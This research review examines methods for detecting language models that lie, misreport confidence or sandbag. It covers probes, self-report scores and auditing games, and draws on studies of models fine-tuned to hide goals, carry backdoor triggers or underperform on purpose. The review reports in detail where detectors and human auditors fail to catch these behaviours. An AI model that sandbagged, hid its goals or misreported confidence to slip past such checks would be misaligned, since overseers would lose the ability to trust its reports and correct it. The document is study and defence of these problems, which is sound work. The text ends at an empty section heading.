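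The researchers examined Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. They averaged each feature over a set of statements and compared the averages between prompts. The averages under honest and neutral prompts were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Those under dishonest prompts differed sharply from the honest ones, most of all around layer 16 of 32 in Llama. A few features were active almost only under one kind of prompt.

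This shows that the order to deceive changed the activations, but not that it flipped the models' representation of truth. Suppose a feature normally responds to true statements but responds to false ones instead under the dishonest prompt. If a set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, the feature's average stays the same, so this measure would miss the kind of flip in the paper's title. It detects a change common to all the statements, which a representation of "I have been told to deceive" would produce.

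The paper also reports that linear probes could predict the model's answer under all three prompts, and concludes that the factual signal survives and the lie comes from later processing. The probes can't establish this either, because the researchers trained a separate one for each prompt, with the instructed answer as its target. When the model follows the dishonest prompt, its answer is the reverse of the truth, so a retrained probe can succeed whether the underlying direction has stayed the same or reversed.

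Training a probe under the neutral prompt and applying it unchanged under the dishonest one could distinguish these possibilities. To test confidence, the probe would need to predict a graded estimate. Until someone runs that test, it is safer to assume that an order to misreport could by itself shift a probe's output.

### Raising stated confidence without asking for a falsehood

In Asad and colleagues' experiment, the persuasive prompt comes closest to pure overstatement. Under this prompt, the model is still meant to give the answer it believes is correct, and only the delivery changes. Compared with the neutral prompt on the same questions, the persuasive prompt raised Qwen's commitment by 0.10 to 0.13 and its reported belief by 0.05 to 0.09. For the other two models, the average changes were 0.05 or less on both ratings.

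So Qwen's reported belief rose when it was defending an answer it had not been told to get wrong. The increase may have been justified, since the persuasive prompt also stresses factual correctness and may have led Qwen to better answers. Or Qwen's confident tone may have carried over into its belief rating. Rating the same answers in a new conversation might have helped separate these explanations, but the researchers did not do this for the persuasive condition. Their finding that demanding certainty does not change reported belief therefore applies only to answers the models were told to get wrong.

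Zhang and colleagues raised stated confidence with no order at all. They placed a short remark before the question and measured its effect on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, across eight classification tasks. Some remarks criticised the model's earlier work, some praised it ("You are a genius"), and some had nothing to do with the task ("Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy"). The ratings again ran from 0 to 10:

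| Remark before the question | Average stated confidence | Correlation with internal probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

All three kinds of remark raised the ratings and weakened their correlation with the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. This is direct evidence that a change in tone can make confidence figures match an internal signal less closely. But the average rating rose only slightly, by at most 0.4 points out of 10. The weaker correlation could also come from a change in the probabilities themselves, or from ratings clustering closer to the top of the scale.

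There is little reason to call these misreports deliberate. Praise might work as a hint to sound confident, but a remark about a toaster gives the model no reason to exaggerate, and that remark had a larger effect on the average than criticism did. The result is most useful as a warning about experimental controls. If researchers compare ratings from a prompt that includes an order to exaggerate with ratings from a prompt that has no added text, some of the difference may come from adding any text at all. An irrelevant sentence of the same length as the order would be a better control.

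### Ordering a particular figure

A direct command causes much larger changes. Cataneo (2026), in *Resisting Correction*, tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B on 500 school-level maths problems. After the model answered, Cataneo gave it an external confidence figure, such as 25%, and asked in several ways how confident it was.

When the prompt required the instruction-tuned model to report the supplied figure of 25%, it reported 25% on average. When the prompt was just "How confident are you?", the model reported 65% on average, and its replies barely correlated with the low figures supplied. Asking it to explain the figure before reporting gave an average of 42%. The base model also followed direct commands almost perfectly.

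Cataneo is interested in safety systems that correct an overconfident model, and so treats the 65% as resistance to correction. But a model that keeps to its own estimate when someone suggests another figure may be reporting honestly. The experiment doesn't show whether 65% was the model's own estimate.

The obedience to commands is more informative here because it shows that even a small model can produce whatever figure it is told to, so a commanded figure need carry no information about the answer. It is still not a test of misreporting, because Cataneo did not compare the commanded figures with an internal readout for the same answers. On problems that the model found hard, 25% may have been a fair estimate. The readout that Cataneo did examine, the probability of the most likely token, would have been little help, since in the base model it correlated with correctness at only 0.035.

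### Understatement

If a model is sure of its answer but is told to report 25% confidence, its report is an understatement. To test this, researchers would choose questions that a model reliably gets right, order it to report low confidence, and compare the reported figure with a readout that the order can't affect. A limited search of preprints found no such experiment, though one may exist. In the closest work, Cataneo orders a model to report low confidence but doesn't select questions it reliably gets right or compare its reports with a separate readout.

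Detectors built for lies told with confidence may mistake a misreported confidence rating for a false answer. Asad and colleagues treat low reported belief as a sign that the answer is false. If a model truthfully names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* but obeys an order to rate that answer at 5%, their detector would correctly flag a problem with the reply but attribute it to the answer instead of the rating. Someone relying on the detector might then throw out a correct answer that the model knew.

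Comparing the rating with one from a new conversation should avoid this mistake. If the order to feign doubt caused the low rating, the model should rate the same answer highly once the order is gone. As noted earlier, Qwen's ratings of its non-deceptive replies to the falsehood prompts rose in a new conversation, but each condition had only 11 to 52 such replies, and Qwen had not been ordered to rate them low. It would be easy to test whether the same happens with correct answers given under a direct order to feign doubt.

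## Tests on models fine-tuned to lie

Asking again in a new conversation removes an instruction to lie but not the effects of fine-tuning, so trained lies are harder to check. They are also closer to the case that worries people most, a model that learns to misreport during its development. The experiments so far involve models that state false facts or deny hidden goals. In one study the models also rated their confidence, but nobody had trained them to misstate the ratings.

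### From prompted lies to trained ones

Cooney and colleagues ran four detectors on prompted and trained lies. For prompted lies, they used about 5,000 trivia answers that models wrote under 64 system prompts encouraging honesty and 64 pushing them to lie through pressure, role-play or a direct order. For trained lies, they asked their 13 fine-tuned models about the hidden behaviours and mixed in control questions that the models should answer honestly. For example, they also asked a model that hides a belief about the user's gender whether it knew the user's age.

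Three of the detectors are familiar from earlier sections: the deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the follow-up probe that asks the model whether it has just lied, and the classifier based on 50 unrelated questions. Cooney and colleagues trained all three afresh for every organism and set each threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests. The table gives median scores:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
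|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The deception probe's balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, almost the level of guessing, but its AUROC was 0.75, so it still ranked most lies above most honest answers. Much of the failure therefore came from the threshold. If the probe flagged 1% of the honest answers in this test too, it caught only about 5% of the lies. The unrelated-questions classifier, by contrast, lost most of its ability to rank lies above honest answers.

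The fourth detector is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the organism's reasoning and reply without the system prompt and rates from 0 to 10 how sure it is that the organism lied. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, compared with 0.95 and 0.97 on prompted lies from the two base models. As noted earlier, part of that 0.82 comes from selecting cases by their reasoning traces. The judge also needs a reasoning trace. On prompted lies from Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which write none, it scored between 0.52 and 0.60.

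All four detectors did better on prompted lies from more capable models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between a detector's balanced accuracy and the model's score on a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Nobody knows whether the same trend holds for trained lies, because all 13 models fine-tuned to lie were made from two closely related models of the same size.

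### Separating the training from the behaviour

The drop could have two causes. Training may change how a lie appears in the network, or denying a hidden belief may be harder to detect than a false trivia answer, whether the model was trained or told to do it. To separate these causes, Cooney and colleagues gave the ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts they had used to build the gender organisms, so that it hid the same belief on instruction, without fine-tuning.

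The deception probe and the unrelated-questions classifier also failed on the prompted version, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51 and AUROCs of at most 0.70, so fine-tuning can't be the main reason they failed on the trained version. The follow-up probe did well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, so Cooney and colleagues attribute its decline on the trained version to fine-tuning.

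That inference is sound, but the control covers only one hidden behaviour and one base model. It also suggests that training has a fairly modest effect on the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated from a published chart that the follow-up probe's AUROC on the trained gender organisms was about 0.83, averaged over both base models. By that estimate, training lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10.

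Detectors could do worse on models that learn to lie in some other way. Cooney and colleagues trained their model organisms to imitate a prompted model, and they acknowledge that the organisms' behaviour probably still resembles prompted behaviour. They also didn't train any organism to evade a detector.

### Better results on the same organisms

A few months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested new probes on the Qwen 3.6 27B versions of seven of these organisms and on their own Bird Labs model. They trained the probes on their large collection of labelled transcripts. Their largest design, the axial probe, is a small transformer that takes in activations from six layers at every token of the last question and answer.

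The researchers asked each fine-tuned model about the goal it had and about goals it lacked, so the same model produced both false and true denials. They then deleted the model's reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and ran the probe twice, once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No". They used the difference between the two probe scores to measure lying.

For comparison, they recorded a self-report score that needs no probe. It is the log-probability the organism gives to "No, I did not respond truthfully" minus the log-probability it gives to "Yes, I did", with each answer cut to its first word. The table leaves out the maths sandbagger, on which the axial probe did worst:

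| Hidden goal or belief | Axial probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Lies the probe caught at a 2% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting Bird Labs | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Protecting animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| User is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
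| User is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |

In these tests, each organism's lies and honest answers concern different subjects, so a probe that scored any talk of animal welfare highly would look like a lie detector on the animal-welfare organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared two organisms that both denied having the Bird Labs goal. The Bird Labs model was lying and the other was telling the truth, and the axial probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 0.995. This comparison keeps the subject the same, but the denials come from different models, and Lin and colleagues showed how easily a detector can learn to recognise the model. The two comparisons have different weaknesses, so no single shortcut easily explains both results.

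The probe did even better when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour. Its AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93 for the organism that treats users as women and from 0.91 to 0.99 for the one that invents citations. The example may have made the hidden goal influence the organism's answer more. But it also added evidence against the denial to the transcript, such as an invented reference, which could also explain the improvement because the probe was trained mainly on lies that contradict their context.

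### How far the two studies conflict

Several differences in method account for much of the apparent conflict between a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and an AUROC above 0.90 for the same models.

Cooney and colleagues trained their follow-up probe only on lies about which country a city is in. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a collection of 28 families of transcripts, from trivia to games of deception. The probes also differ in design, since the follow-up probe reads a single layer at a single token. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to measure how much the design matters by scoring several probes on how well they separated false denials from honest answers to control questions. The axial probe's median AUROC was 0.94, against 0.75 for the follow-up probe. Simple single-layer probes trained on the larger collection reached medians of 0.74 to 0.86 at the four deeper layers they tried. Depending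 on the layer, the axial design explains from about half of the gap to all of it.

The 0.94 somewhat overstates the axial probe's performance, because in that comparison the probe read the denials together with the reasoning, where the organism states its goal. With the reasoning deleted, as in the table above, the probe's median over the same seven organisms is 0.90. Scores dropped most for the gender organisms, from an average of 0.95 to about 0.82. The honest answers also differed between the two tests, so removing the reasoning may not explain the whole change.

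Both teams kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues also dropped honest denials whose reasoning looked suspicious to a monitor, which probably removed some hard cases.

The choice of metric matters most. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies across the eight organisms, which is equivalent to a balanced accuracy of

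½ (0.40 + 0.98) = 0.69

This is only slightly above the 0.65 that Cooney and colleagues reported for their follow-up probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used a more favourable threshold, because they set it separately for each organism using that organism's honest answers. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which of its answers were honest.

The studies disagree about how strong a signal trained lies leave in a model's activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues have the better evidence on this, since they found a stronger signal in the same fine-tuned models by changing the probe and its training data. But in both studies, a detector strict enough to avoid frequent false alarms missed most of a typical model's lies.

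### Asking the model about its own lies

The self-report score did about as well as the axial probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight organisms, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The self-report score caught a median of 39% of the lies at the same false-positive rate. An organism could get a high AUROC without admitting to any of its lies. It could answer "Yes" after every lie, as long as it gave "Yes" slightly less probability after lies than after honest answers.

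This weakens the case for probes, at least on these organisms, because a score based on two token probabilities did about as well as a specially trained network. But the methods failed on different organisms. The self-report score was far better on the two gender organisms, while the probe was better on the ones that flatter researchers and invent citations. Self-report also looks easier to defeat, since a developer or a training process could reward the model for answering this exact question with a firm "Yes".

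Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic had found a similar pattern a year earlier. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), they tested Claude models in five settings, three of which used models fine-tuned to lie or conceal something. One model obeys instructions written in a simple cipher and denies knowing about them. Another tries to please the automated systems that score models in training, and hides this goal by inventing innocent reasons for its behaviour. A third does badly at maths unless the prompt contains a password. In the other two settings, an ordinary Claude model lies under pressure.

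The simplest detection method tested was to show a model a transcript of its own reply and ask it to rate how likely the reply was to contain a false statement. This had an average AUROC of 0.82, and the more complicated methods tested did no better. Quoting the transcript in a new prompt worked better than asking a follow-up question in the original conversation. Evidently, a model fine-tuned to lie in one context will sometimes rate the lie as likely false when shown it in another.

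However, the average makes the results on trained lying look better than they are. It includes the two settings without fine-tuning, one of which Wang and colleagues expected to be easy, and scores for the model with the hidden goal were much lower than the rest. Wang and colleagues also hadn't trained any of the models to defend its lies when acting as a judge.

The researchers then trained the models to be more honest, using examples unrelated to the test questions in which a model with a deceptive system prompt admits to its instructions or confesses to an earlier lie. The average share of honest answers rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when they also used a prompt asking for honesty. When judging their own statements, the retrained models reached an AUROC of 0.88. Further training on computer code or ordinary instructions had a clearly smaller effect, so the gains from honesty training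 did not come only from further training disrupting a fragile tendency to lie.

Researchers could try the same approach on confidence by training a suspect model to be honest on unrelated subjects and then asking for its confidence again. The result would be harder to interpret than a confession, because if the figure fell from 95% to 60%, the model might have stopped exaggerating or might have learned that lower figures sound honest.

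Probes did poorly in this study. Wang and colleagues used the probe settings of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku and got an AUROC of 0.70 on role-played lies, compared with a published 0.96 on Llama 3.3 70B. Having the probe read only the last token raised the AUROC to 0.82. Probes also did poorly on the model with the hidden goal, and the researchers abandoned them, though they note that further development might have improved the results. Their probes were simple and had narrow training data, like those Cooney and colleagues tried later, so their poor performance is weak evidence about the kind of probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues built.

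### Two kinds of training and their effect on confidence ratings

Asad and colleagues came closest to studying misreported confidence, because their fine-tuned models rated their own answers. They used two kinds of training, which produced very different ratings.

The researchers used preference fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 ethical dilemmas, with the unethical option as the correct reply. The examples contained no confidence ratings and no instruction to deceive. They then tested the model with a neutral prompt on DeceptionBench and MASK, the two benchmarks it had not trained on. Compared with the original model, its average commitment rose by 0.10 on DeceptionBench and 0.11 on MASK, while its average reported belief moved by at most 0.002. The change was clearer in replies that the monitor classified as deceptive both before and after training. The share of these with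 commitment in the top two categories rose from 5% to 40% on DeceptionBench and from 8% to 37% on MASK.

The retrained model still rated its deceptive replies as unlikely to be true. On DeceptionBench, its reported belief averaged 0.21 for these replies and 0.86 for the others. When it rated them in a new conversation, the averages were 0.35 and 0.80. When shown its deceptive replies one at a time, it called 95 to 99% of them deceptive. Yet when it had to choose which of two replies it would be more likely to write, it picked the deceptive one in 74% of DeceptionBench pairs, up from 31% before training.

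So training can make a model more willing to commit to an answer without making it rate the answer as more likely to be true. If confidence is measured with a single question, the greater commitment might inflate the reported figure. This inflation would be a side effect of training on something else, and Asad and colleagues did not test for it.

The second kind of training gave models the backdoor described earlier, which made them answer falsely when the prompt contained an irrelevant cue. The cue, or trigger, was a female name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. Of the 12 models that Asad and colleagues tried, six switched between true and false answers reliably enough and gave usable ratings. Two of the six are the models that rated their false answers at 0.844 and 0.866. The other four averaged 0.45 to 0.60, still far above the 0.05 to 0.12 that models gave to false answers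 they had been told to write.

Low reported belief remained a weak to moderate sign of a false answer in five of the six models, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.85. The sixth was a Qwen2.5-72B model triggered by female names. In that model, reported belief, commitment and average token probability all identified false answers no better than chance. Training can also change a model's token probabilities, so they are not a neutral standard for checking a fine-tuned model's ratings.

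There are good reasons to think that the high ratings reflect a changed belief rather than lying. No prompt told these models to deceive anyone, and in their written reasoning they usually treated the false answer as correct. The monitor found signs of deception in only 11 to 25% of the false answers. The original training also used one-word answers, so it never taught the models to falsify a rating, and they would have had to extend the deception to a new kind of question by themselves. It is also possible that the trigger produces the wrong word by learned reflex and the model then rates whatever it has just written.

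Without the trigger, all six models answered about 95 to 97% of the questions correctly, so they still have the correct knowledge. Whether a triggered answer counts as a lie depends on the definition. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know that the statement is false in the context where it makes it. Wang and colleagues require only that the model generally knows this, even if something has temporarily confused it. Under the second definition, a triggered answer could be a lie even if the model sincerely rates it as very likely true.

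The stricter definition is more useful for confidence figures. If the trigger raises the model's actual estimate for an answer to 87%, "87% sure" is an accurate report of that estimate, even if the answer is wrong.

### The missing test for confidence

None of these models learned to misstate its confidence while keeping its answers unchanged, and a limited search found no model organism that does. The nearest match, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instead trains a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to make its stated confidence more informative by matching it to how consistently the model answers a question.

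According to the same paper, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for their confidence as a percentage, give a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Training can therefore hardly make such a model exaggerate its confidence. A researcher would have to train it to understate its confidence or start from a larger model whose figures vary.

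The method that Cooney and colleagues used for hidden goals could also be used to train a model to misreport its confidence, starting from a system prompt that tells the model to answer as usual but overstate its confidence on certain subjects. Testing the detectors on the prompted model first would show whether they can catch this kind of misreport at all, so that a failure on the trained model isn't wrongly attributed to the training.

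## Tests on models that hide what they can do

A model can hide an ability by getting questions wrong on purpose, without saying anything about itself. The main experiments on this kind of sandbagging measure performance rather than stated confidence, so they provide only indirect evidence about misreported confidence.

### Hidden ability and understated confidence

A model can hide its ability by deliberately answering worse than it could, which is called sandbagging, or by reporting less confidence than it has. It can do either without the other. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia. In this table of invented figures, the model knows that the answer is Canberra in the first three rows but not in the last.

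| Behaviour | Reply | Internal confidence in the answer given | Internal confidence in Canberra | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understates its confidence | "Canberra, 30% sure" | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| Answers wrongly, honest figure | "Sydney, 3% sure" | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Answers wrongly, inflated figure | "Sydney, 70% sure" | 0.03 | 0.95 | +0.67 |
| Doesn't know | "Sydney, 40% sure" | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 |

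Sandbagging doesn't produce the negative gap that understated confidence does. A sandbagging model has to overstate its confidence in the wrong answer to make the mistake look sincere. If it reports its confidence in that answer accurately, the gap is zero, as it is for a model that can't answer correctly. To catch this case, a researcher needs a readout of the model's confidence in the other possible answers as well as the one it gave.

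*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* describes such a readout, based on a forensic test. In that test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and looks for a stronger response to it. The method gives the model a question with candidate answers and uses its activations to identify the one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions whose answers the models didn't know and 0.25 for guessing. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, but fell to the level of unknown questions after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge.

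This is good evidence that a readout can separate a model that won't answer from one that can't. But a model that replies "Canberra, 30% sure" has given the answer it recognises as correct, so there is no mismatch between the answer it gives and the one it recognises. Detecting that 30% is too low requires estimating how confident the model is in Canberra.

### Early results from the UK AI Security Institute

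In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested simple detectors on models told to underperform. The experiments, which Bloom and Cooney describe in *White Box Control at UK AISI*, began with Llama 3.1 8B on mostly multiple-choice tests. The researchers labelled an answer as sandbagged if the model got the question right without the instruction to underperform and wrong with it. They compared a probe trained on true and false statements by honest and dishonest characters with a second model that read the answers and any written reasoning.

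The probe did well throughout, while the second model did worse on harder tests. The second model tended to notice wrong answers and infer sandbagging from them, which works only if it can solve the questions itself. Evaluators are most interested in questions that earlier models couldn't solve, so a weaker, more trusted model would struggle to judge the answers. The comparison also favoured the probe, because the researchers hid the instruction to sandbag from the second model, but traces of it could remain in the activations that the probe read.

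The team then gave Llama 3.3 70B 78 hacking puzzles, in which a model uses programming tools to find a hidden string. Telling Llama to do badly lowered its success rate from 46% to 26%. The probe's AUROC was 0.97 or 0.99, depending on how the researchers combined its scores across a transcript, and the second model's was 0.74. With a threshold set on ordinary chats, the probe caught 15 of the only 17 sandbagged attempts (88%) and flagged 2% of the honest ones. Bloom and Cooney warn that this result is sensitive to how one sets the threshold. Even on simple tests, the scores for honest and sandbagged answers were closer together in the larger model than in the smaller one.

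Some of the probe's false alarms had understandable causes. It reacted when an honest model had failed many times and was writing code that would probably not work. It also reacted to mentions of a file described in a transcript as "incorrectly redacted". The reaction to doubtful code might reflect low confidence, which would be useful to measure, but the reaction to the file suggests the probe also responds to the topic of error.

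The team fine-tuned four models to sandbag. The probe worked well on one that had learned to reproduce prompted sandbagging, and less well on the other three.

The institute also searched 2,700 transcripts from its own tests in early 2025. A monitoring model flagged 12 as possible sandbagging, and human reviewers rejected all 12 flags. The monitor had caught 84% of staged cases, but the researchers had told the models in those cases to leave notes about their strategy. The search is therefore weak evidence that models weren't sandbagging without writing it down.

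### The auditing game

Real auditors don't know in advance which models are sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues reproduced this situation in an auditing game. A team of auditors had to work out which of five models were sandbagging and on which tests. The two sandbaggers were Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks, and Oak, which underperformed only on the hacking puzzles. To win, the auditors had to give each sandbagger a probability of at least 90% and each benign model at most 50%, with evidence that a referee could follow.

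The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. They then had another 80 in which they could also fine-tune the models. Throughout, they could compare the suspects with Llama 3.1 8B, which they knew to be benign. These are the overall probabilities of sandbagging they gave:

| Model | Actual status | Before fine-tuning access | After fine-tuning access |
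|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling every model benign would have got three right. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities, because the rules rewarded extreme ones.

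Most of the early mistakes came from transcripts and prompts. The auditors expected a new prompt to help a sandbagger more than a benign model, but benign models often improved just as much, even with apparently random prompts. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B was misleading. An automated transcript reader treated Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% on one test as a sign that it was aiming for 50%. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, yet the auditors found its failures suspicious because they expected it to be more capable. Their suspicion depended on an assumption about the very ability they were trying to measure.

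The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but the auditors gave these scores little weight because they couldn't establish that the probes were detecting deception. Later analysis showed that the scores were better evidence than the auditors realised, since they were higher when Cedar was sandbagging than when the password unlocked it, even after accounting for wrong answers. Maple's scores also looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when the researchers later used a larger, more varied set. On Oak, the auditors rightly rejected the probe after finding that its scores didn't rise when they told the model to sandbag. A confidence readout needs the same kind of check on the model under investigation, because success on another model doesn't show that it works there.

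Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from a test exposed Cedar by raising its performance on that test above its password-unlocked level. The auditors ran out of time to try this on the hacking puzzles, so they missed Oak. Later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. But Baobab, a benign model, also gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the auditors went on suspecting it. Many benign models can improve with training, so a gain alone does not show that a model was hiding its ability.

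*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that flagged a sandbagging version of Gemma 2 from its activations on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The method doesn't require reading many answers, but an anomaly in the activations doesn't establish that a model is failing on purpose.

The game had only one team of auditors, and both sandbaggers were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, so its results aren't enough to estimate error rates reliably. The sandbaggers were also probably unaware that they were underperforming, which could have made them harder to catch with a deception probe.

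### The maths sandbagger

The maths sandbagger from Cooney and colleagues makes deliberate mistakes in English but answers the same questions correctly in Spanish. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on the model's denials when the conversation already contained an example of the sandbagging. Without an example, its AUROC was 0.63, and it caught only 13 of 282 false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%.

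Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the trait until it sees an example. If so, the probe was correct not to flag the other denials. Their second tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It caught only 18 of the 282 denials. They speculate that wording may also contribute, since this organism reasons that it is trained to underperform, while the gender organism reasons that it knows the user's gender.

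The missing-belief explanation is less convincing because the organism had usually acknowledged the trait in its reasoning just before denying it, since the researchers kept only denials whose reasoning revealed the trait. In a related test that left the reasoning in place, the probe's AUROC was still only 0.70. The activation oracle reached 0.80 on the denials where the probe reached 0.63, so the activations contained information that the probe missed.

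The test doesn't rule out that the example also helped just by adding evidence against the denial. The honest denials were about other hidden goals and followed examples from those subjects, so the probe might have been reacting to a wrong maths answer earlier in the conversation. Researchers could check this by putting the same wrong answer before an honest denial. To test the belief itself, they could give the model a reason to do well on a maths test and let it choose whether to take the test in English or Spanish.

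A weak probe currently explains the result at least as well as a missing belief does. Still, a belief may appear only in some contexts. A model may have no readable estimate of its maths ability until it tries a problem, so confidence tests are safer when they use a readout for a particular answer rather than for a general claim about ability.

### Restoring hidden ability from the inside

Researchers can also look for the internal change that suppresses an ability and try to reverse it. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) did this with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. They made the models sandbag on multiple-choice science questions through instructions, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen behaviour. Each model also answered normally in an honest condition.

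Their method edits the residual stream, the running total of activations that every layer reads and adds to:

1. They record the residual stream for 40 questions in both the honest and the sandbagging condition.
2. At each layer, they subtract the sandbagging average from the honest average and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, v.
3. They calculate t, the average position along v in the honest condition.
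4. While the model is sandbagging, they set its position along v to t at one layer and leave everything else there unchanged:

h → h + (t − h · v) v

Here h is the residual stream at that layer. They measure success as the share of the lost accuracy that the edit restores:

recovery = (edited accuracy − sandbagged accuracy) / (honest accuracy − sandbagged accuracy)

If a model scores 90% when answering honestly, 20% when sandbagging and 87% after the edit, recovery is 67/70, or 96%. Editing a single layer recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs, and median recovery was 96%. Because t is the same for every question, the edit can't supply the answers, so the model must already have been able to work them out.

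The effect of an edit depends on which layer is edited. Tan and colleagues propose that early layers detect the cue to sandbag and record it along v, and that a later layer uses this signal to determine the answer. If so, an edit has to come late enough that subsequent layers don't restore the signal, but before the answer is determined. The layer where the sandbagging signal grew most predicted the best layer to edit, with a correlation of 0.84. In one of the five unsuccessful runs, the signal was still growing after the answer had begun to form. Editing one layer in that run recovered 44% of the lost accuracy, while editing five recovered 76%.

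The method failed in all 15 runs of a fourth kind of sandbagger, in which suppression changes the activations across many layers. For these, the researchers instead inserted the attention data the model had stored while reading the password. This is mathematically equivalent to including the password in the prompt, so it restored full accuracy, as they had proved it would. Surprisingly, stored data from a wrong password in the same format worked about as well.

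Both methods need an honest condition to copy, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model may not have. They also don't establish intent. Tan and colleagues use the term "sandbagging intent" for what early layers record, but they found the direction by comparing two conditions, and a learned reflex could produce the same difference.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that edits of this kind recovered as much multiple-choice ability in eleven password-locked models as fine-tuning did. The direction also detected sandbagging on new datasets, but not sandbagging that researchers had produced in a different way, so a detector built from one known sandbagging model may miss others.

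*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The researchers gave four models the same 400 questions with honest and sandbagging prompts. For each prompt, they linked the quarter of head pairs whose outputs varied together most strongly. They also sorted the heads into groups using separate honest data.

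Heads had fewer links within their own groups when a model was sandbagging, in all 16 combinations of four models and four grouping methods. The average share of possible links fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, while rewording the honest prompt changed it by at most 0.24 points. But the 16 results aren't independent, because each model's activations appear in four of them. The reworded prompt was also still honest, so part of the drop might come from following an unusual instruction rather than from sandbagging itself.

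Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered more ability than switching off random heads, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when models answered honestly. It also made other methods more effective. Llama 3.3 70B scored 16.5% on a general knowledge test when sandbagging. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised its score to 20%, and switching off the selected heads as well raised it to 47%. This shows that the heads affect performance, but Niyigaba and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link between the network changes and sandbagging.

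### Recovering ability without proving intent

Taylor and colleagues argue that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A detector has to catch sandbaggers without flagging benign models. An evaluator who only wants to measure what a model can do has to bring out its full ability, but doesn't need to know why it was hidden. Baobab's 10-point gain, which was a false alarm for the auditors, would still be useful to such an evaluator.

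*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) assumes that a model is already under suspicion and aims to recover what it knows. It focuses on work such as security review, where a model might find a vulnerability and not report it. Overseers usually have no answer key for such work, which makes recovery harder because fine-tuning needs correct demonstrations. There may be nobody who can provide them for open-ended research or a review of unfamiliar code.

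The evidence for easy recovery also comes mostly from models with artificial locks. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reason to sandbag might resist, for example by performing well in training and underperforming elsewhere. Fine-tuning can also add ability. It raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while the password restored only 13, so the gain from fine-tuning overstated how much ability Oak had been hiding. Editing activations with a fixed value is less likely to teach a model anything new, but it requires access to the model's internals.

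Proving intent still matters for other decisions. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that sandbagging could point to other deceptive behaviour. A developer who restores a model's test score without learning why it was low could therefore miss a wider problem. The paper also notes that outside testers don't always have the access needed to train a model.

### Recovering an honest confidence figure

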